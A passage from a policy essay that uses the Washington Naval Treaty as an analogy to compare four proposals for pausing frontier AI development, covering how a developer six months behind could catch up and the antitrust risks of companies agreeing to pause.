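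In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain agreed the same for Hong Kong. An American fleet would then have no first-class base west of Hawaii, so Japan could expect to dominate its own waters even at 60 per cent. Japan also escaped a race it could not afford, when the navy took nearly a third of the national budget. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing, and that only the United States could lend it enough. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if pressed.

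The Washington Naval Treaty contained several of the protective clauses. It took effect only after all five powers had ratified it, in August 1923, and it scheduled when each could begin replacing its old ships. It had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Its main gap was that it limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the powers began to compete in cruisers instead.

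Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Katō Kanji, the delegation's senior naval expert, had opposed it in Washington. The minister who had defended it died a week after the treaty took effect. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan 70 per cent in light cruisers and equality in submarines but held it to about 60 in heavy cruisers. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had agreed to this treaty. By 1934 the navy was demanding an equal upper limit for everyone, which the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice that December, and the Washington treaty lapsed for all five powers at the end of 1936.

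Japan probably did worse without the treaty than under it. The United States had far more industry, and for years it didn't build up to the treaty's limits. In 1941 Japanese planners estimated that their fleet, then about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Katō Tomosaburō had compared the ratio with an unlimited race, but his opponents compared it with equality. A trailing developer's board could make the same shift a few years after accepting second place. The treaty also gave Japan its compensation at the start. The Americans could not quickly make up for 14 years without new fortifications, so Japan kept much of the benefit when it left. A leader would avoid that mistake by spreading the compensation over time and providing each part only while the trailing developer complies.

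### Four AI proposals and a developer six months behind

The four main proposals for AI differ in how much catching up they allow. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the earliest, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. The latest is Amodei's outline of November 2026.

| | Who must stop | Limit on chips | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Developers of models similar to one that failed a safety test | None | Developers, once they meet set safety thresholds |
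| Anthropic, June 2026 | Well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries | Not stated | Left open |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | None, apart from export controls | A government agency |
| Plan A | The whole world, led by the United States and China | Joint control of all AI chips | The two governments together |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The leader will usually reach a dangerous capability first. Suppose the leader, A, has a model that fails at 100 points and again at 120, and each repair takes three months. The models of a trailing developer, B, are not yet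 similar, so B keeps working. If A shares the repairs, B never has to stop, and it catches up ten months after the first failure. B also learns from each warning what A's model can do.

A broader definition of "similar" would stop B too. But it would also let a careless B stop A by failing a test with a weaker model, even if A had already solved the problem. A also has less reason to test thoroughly because it knows that a failed test will delay it by three months.

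Anthropic paid more attention to cheating when it described a verified joint pause in June. It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". A developer six months behind is surely near the frontier, so it would have to take part. It is less clear whether it would have to stop at once, because Anthropic wanted everyone to stop "under the same conditions". That could mean on the same date, in which case B stops with A, or at the same level of capability, which gives B five months to catch up. Anthropic said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it didn't propose answers. It also didn't mention chips, so B could keep building data centres under either reading.

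*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would let the government block training. Its newest element is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

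If "significantly more capable" means better than anything that exists, B never has to wait. With a 90-day wait, A would do its research with models at least three months old. B's newest model is as good as A's from six months ago, so A's research tools would still be three months ahead. But if the agency lengthened the wait to nine months, the length the AI Futures Project had suggested for American companies in August, A's tools would be three months behind B's. The leader loses its advantage in research tools if the wait applies only to the leader and is longer than its lead. A would keep that advantage if every developer had to wait nine months after training its own model.

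If A releases its model to customers during the wait, B could also subscribe and use it for B's own research while A's engineers are not allowed to use it for theirs. The wording of Amodei's proposal seems broad enough to forbid this, but A or an inspector would have to find out what B was doing with its subscription.

Amodei also wants to block models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, notes that Amodei now prefers this to a limit on computing power for capability research. If A can meet the safety standard and B can't, A continues and B has to stay below that level of capability. If neither can, A has to stop there and B catches up. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of its technical staff to safety and security and is moving over 100 more, so it may well expect to meet the standard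 when its competitors can't.

A Chinese developer six months behind could ignore an American law. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rule that keeps a country's newest models out of its own AI research lowers the chance that its companies cause a catastrophe, but raises the worldwide chance of one if a foreign follower keeps racing. The rule causes most of its delay late, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. Amodei relies on export controls to hold China back and hopes for cooperation later.

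The wait may not slow anyone much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which by the same modelling would cause a delay of about two weeks if it lasted throughout the period of fastest progress. Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November until at least January, but Lifland thinks this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate and compares the plan to driving near a cliff in thick fog at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Still,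 a step this small gives a competitor little chance to catch up, which is presumably why Anthropic could take it alone.

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, goes much further, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China would declare their computing power and temporarily stop all training. Training would then resume with open algorithms, so that each side could see the other's research. According to Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's originators, wants openness about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Both countries would have the same ceiling on capability and would raise it at the same time.

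Under Plan A, a developer six months behind could read the leader's methods, train its own model and reach the ceiling. This is deliberate, because the plan aims to keep any one company or country from monopolising superintelligence. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes it as letting many companies and countries catch up near the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, says China would probably sign because it is losing and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

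The plan therefore offers generous benefits to the trailing parties and asks the leader to give up its lead. Its creators expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, and they deal with it by assuming that the American government acts wisely. *A short summary of AI 2040* points out that they don't explain how to create the political will. To accept the plan, a leader would need to believe, as its creators do, that the alternative is quite likely to be a catastrophe.

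Plan A, by contrast, has the strongest protection of the four against secret catching up. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records, and the project estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent of them. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's models, the hidden 1.5 per cent could support research at about an eighth of full speed. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them.

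That last arrangement has to work, because the plan keeps adding chips. Thomas Larsen, one of the project's members, accepts that these would speed up a renewed race if the machines survived. The main pause, at the level of top human experts, is also supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040, but the longest-lasting agreement in the examples from *Agreements Have a Clock* stops being worth keeping after less than three. The examples show how much Plan A depends on its tight control of chips, but they don't show that it would fail, because they don't assume such control.

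### Why companies cannot simply agree

American companies that signed any of these agreements privately could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could be one of these, since it is in form a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that agreed would not consider whether the pause improved safety.

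A court might also reject safety as a justification under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a judge could be more sympathetic about AI because a catastrophe would mainly harm people who are not parties to any sale. He cites a case about televised college football, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), for the rule against limiting output. The Court did weigh the benefits in that case, because teams can't play without agreeing on some things, but AI developers can sell their products without agreeing to a pause. Few companies would want to test the safety argument in court, because if they lost they would owe three times the damage they had caused. State attorneys general could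 sue even if federal officials chose not to.

The clauses that protect a pause against cheating make the legal problem worse. As Felstead puts it, the features that make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A good pause agreement would name the parties, the date and the penalties, and inspectors would record when each company stopped. In an ordinary cartel case, by contrast, the plaintiff may have to infer a secret agreement from prices that moved together.

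Companies could reduce the legal risk by promising less. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but A has no assurance that B will stop. Felstead also discusses a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. That would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

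A statute avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. Developers may also lobby for such a law together, since the lobbying protection from the railroad case covers them. B doesn't have to sign a law, so Congress could freeze every developer at its present level without paying B anything, although B would lobby against it. That works only within one country, and China would still need a reason to agree. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In the meantime, he would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge by the rule of reason.

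His warning came in June 2026, and a lawsuit followed that September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed it on 18 September in the federal court for Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

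In that essay, Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual because it is all public, but it may not amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Three company leaders applauded an essay, but that did not settle how much to slow down or when. September press coverage, including Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, was about the suit's filing, and no ruling had been reported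 by early December.

Since then, the companies have given the plaintiffs more to cite. Anthropic has announced its waiting period and its delay in training, and OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. If that is true of both companies, they have a good defence, but neither can count on the other to continue its restraint.
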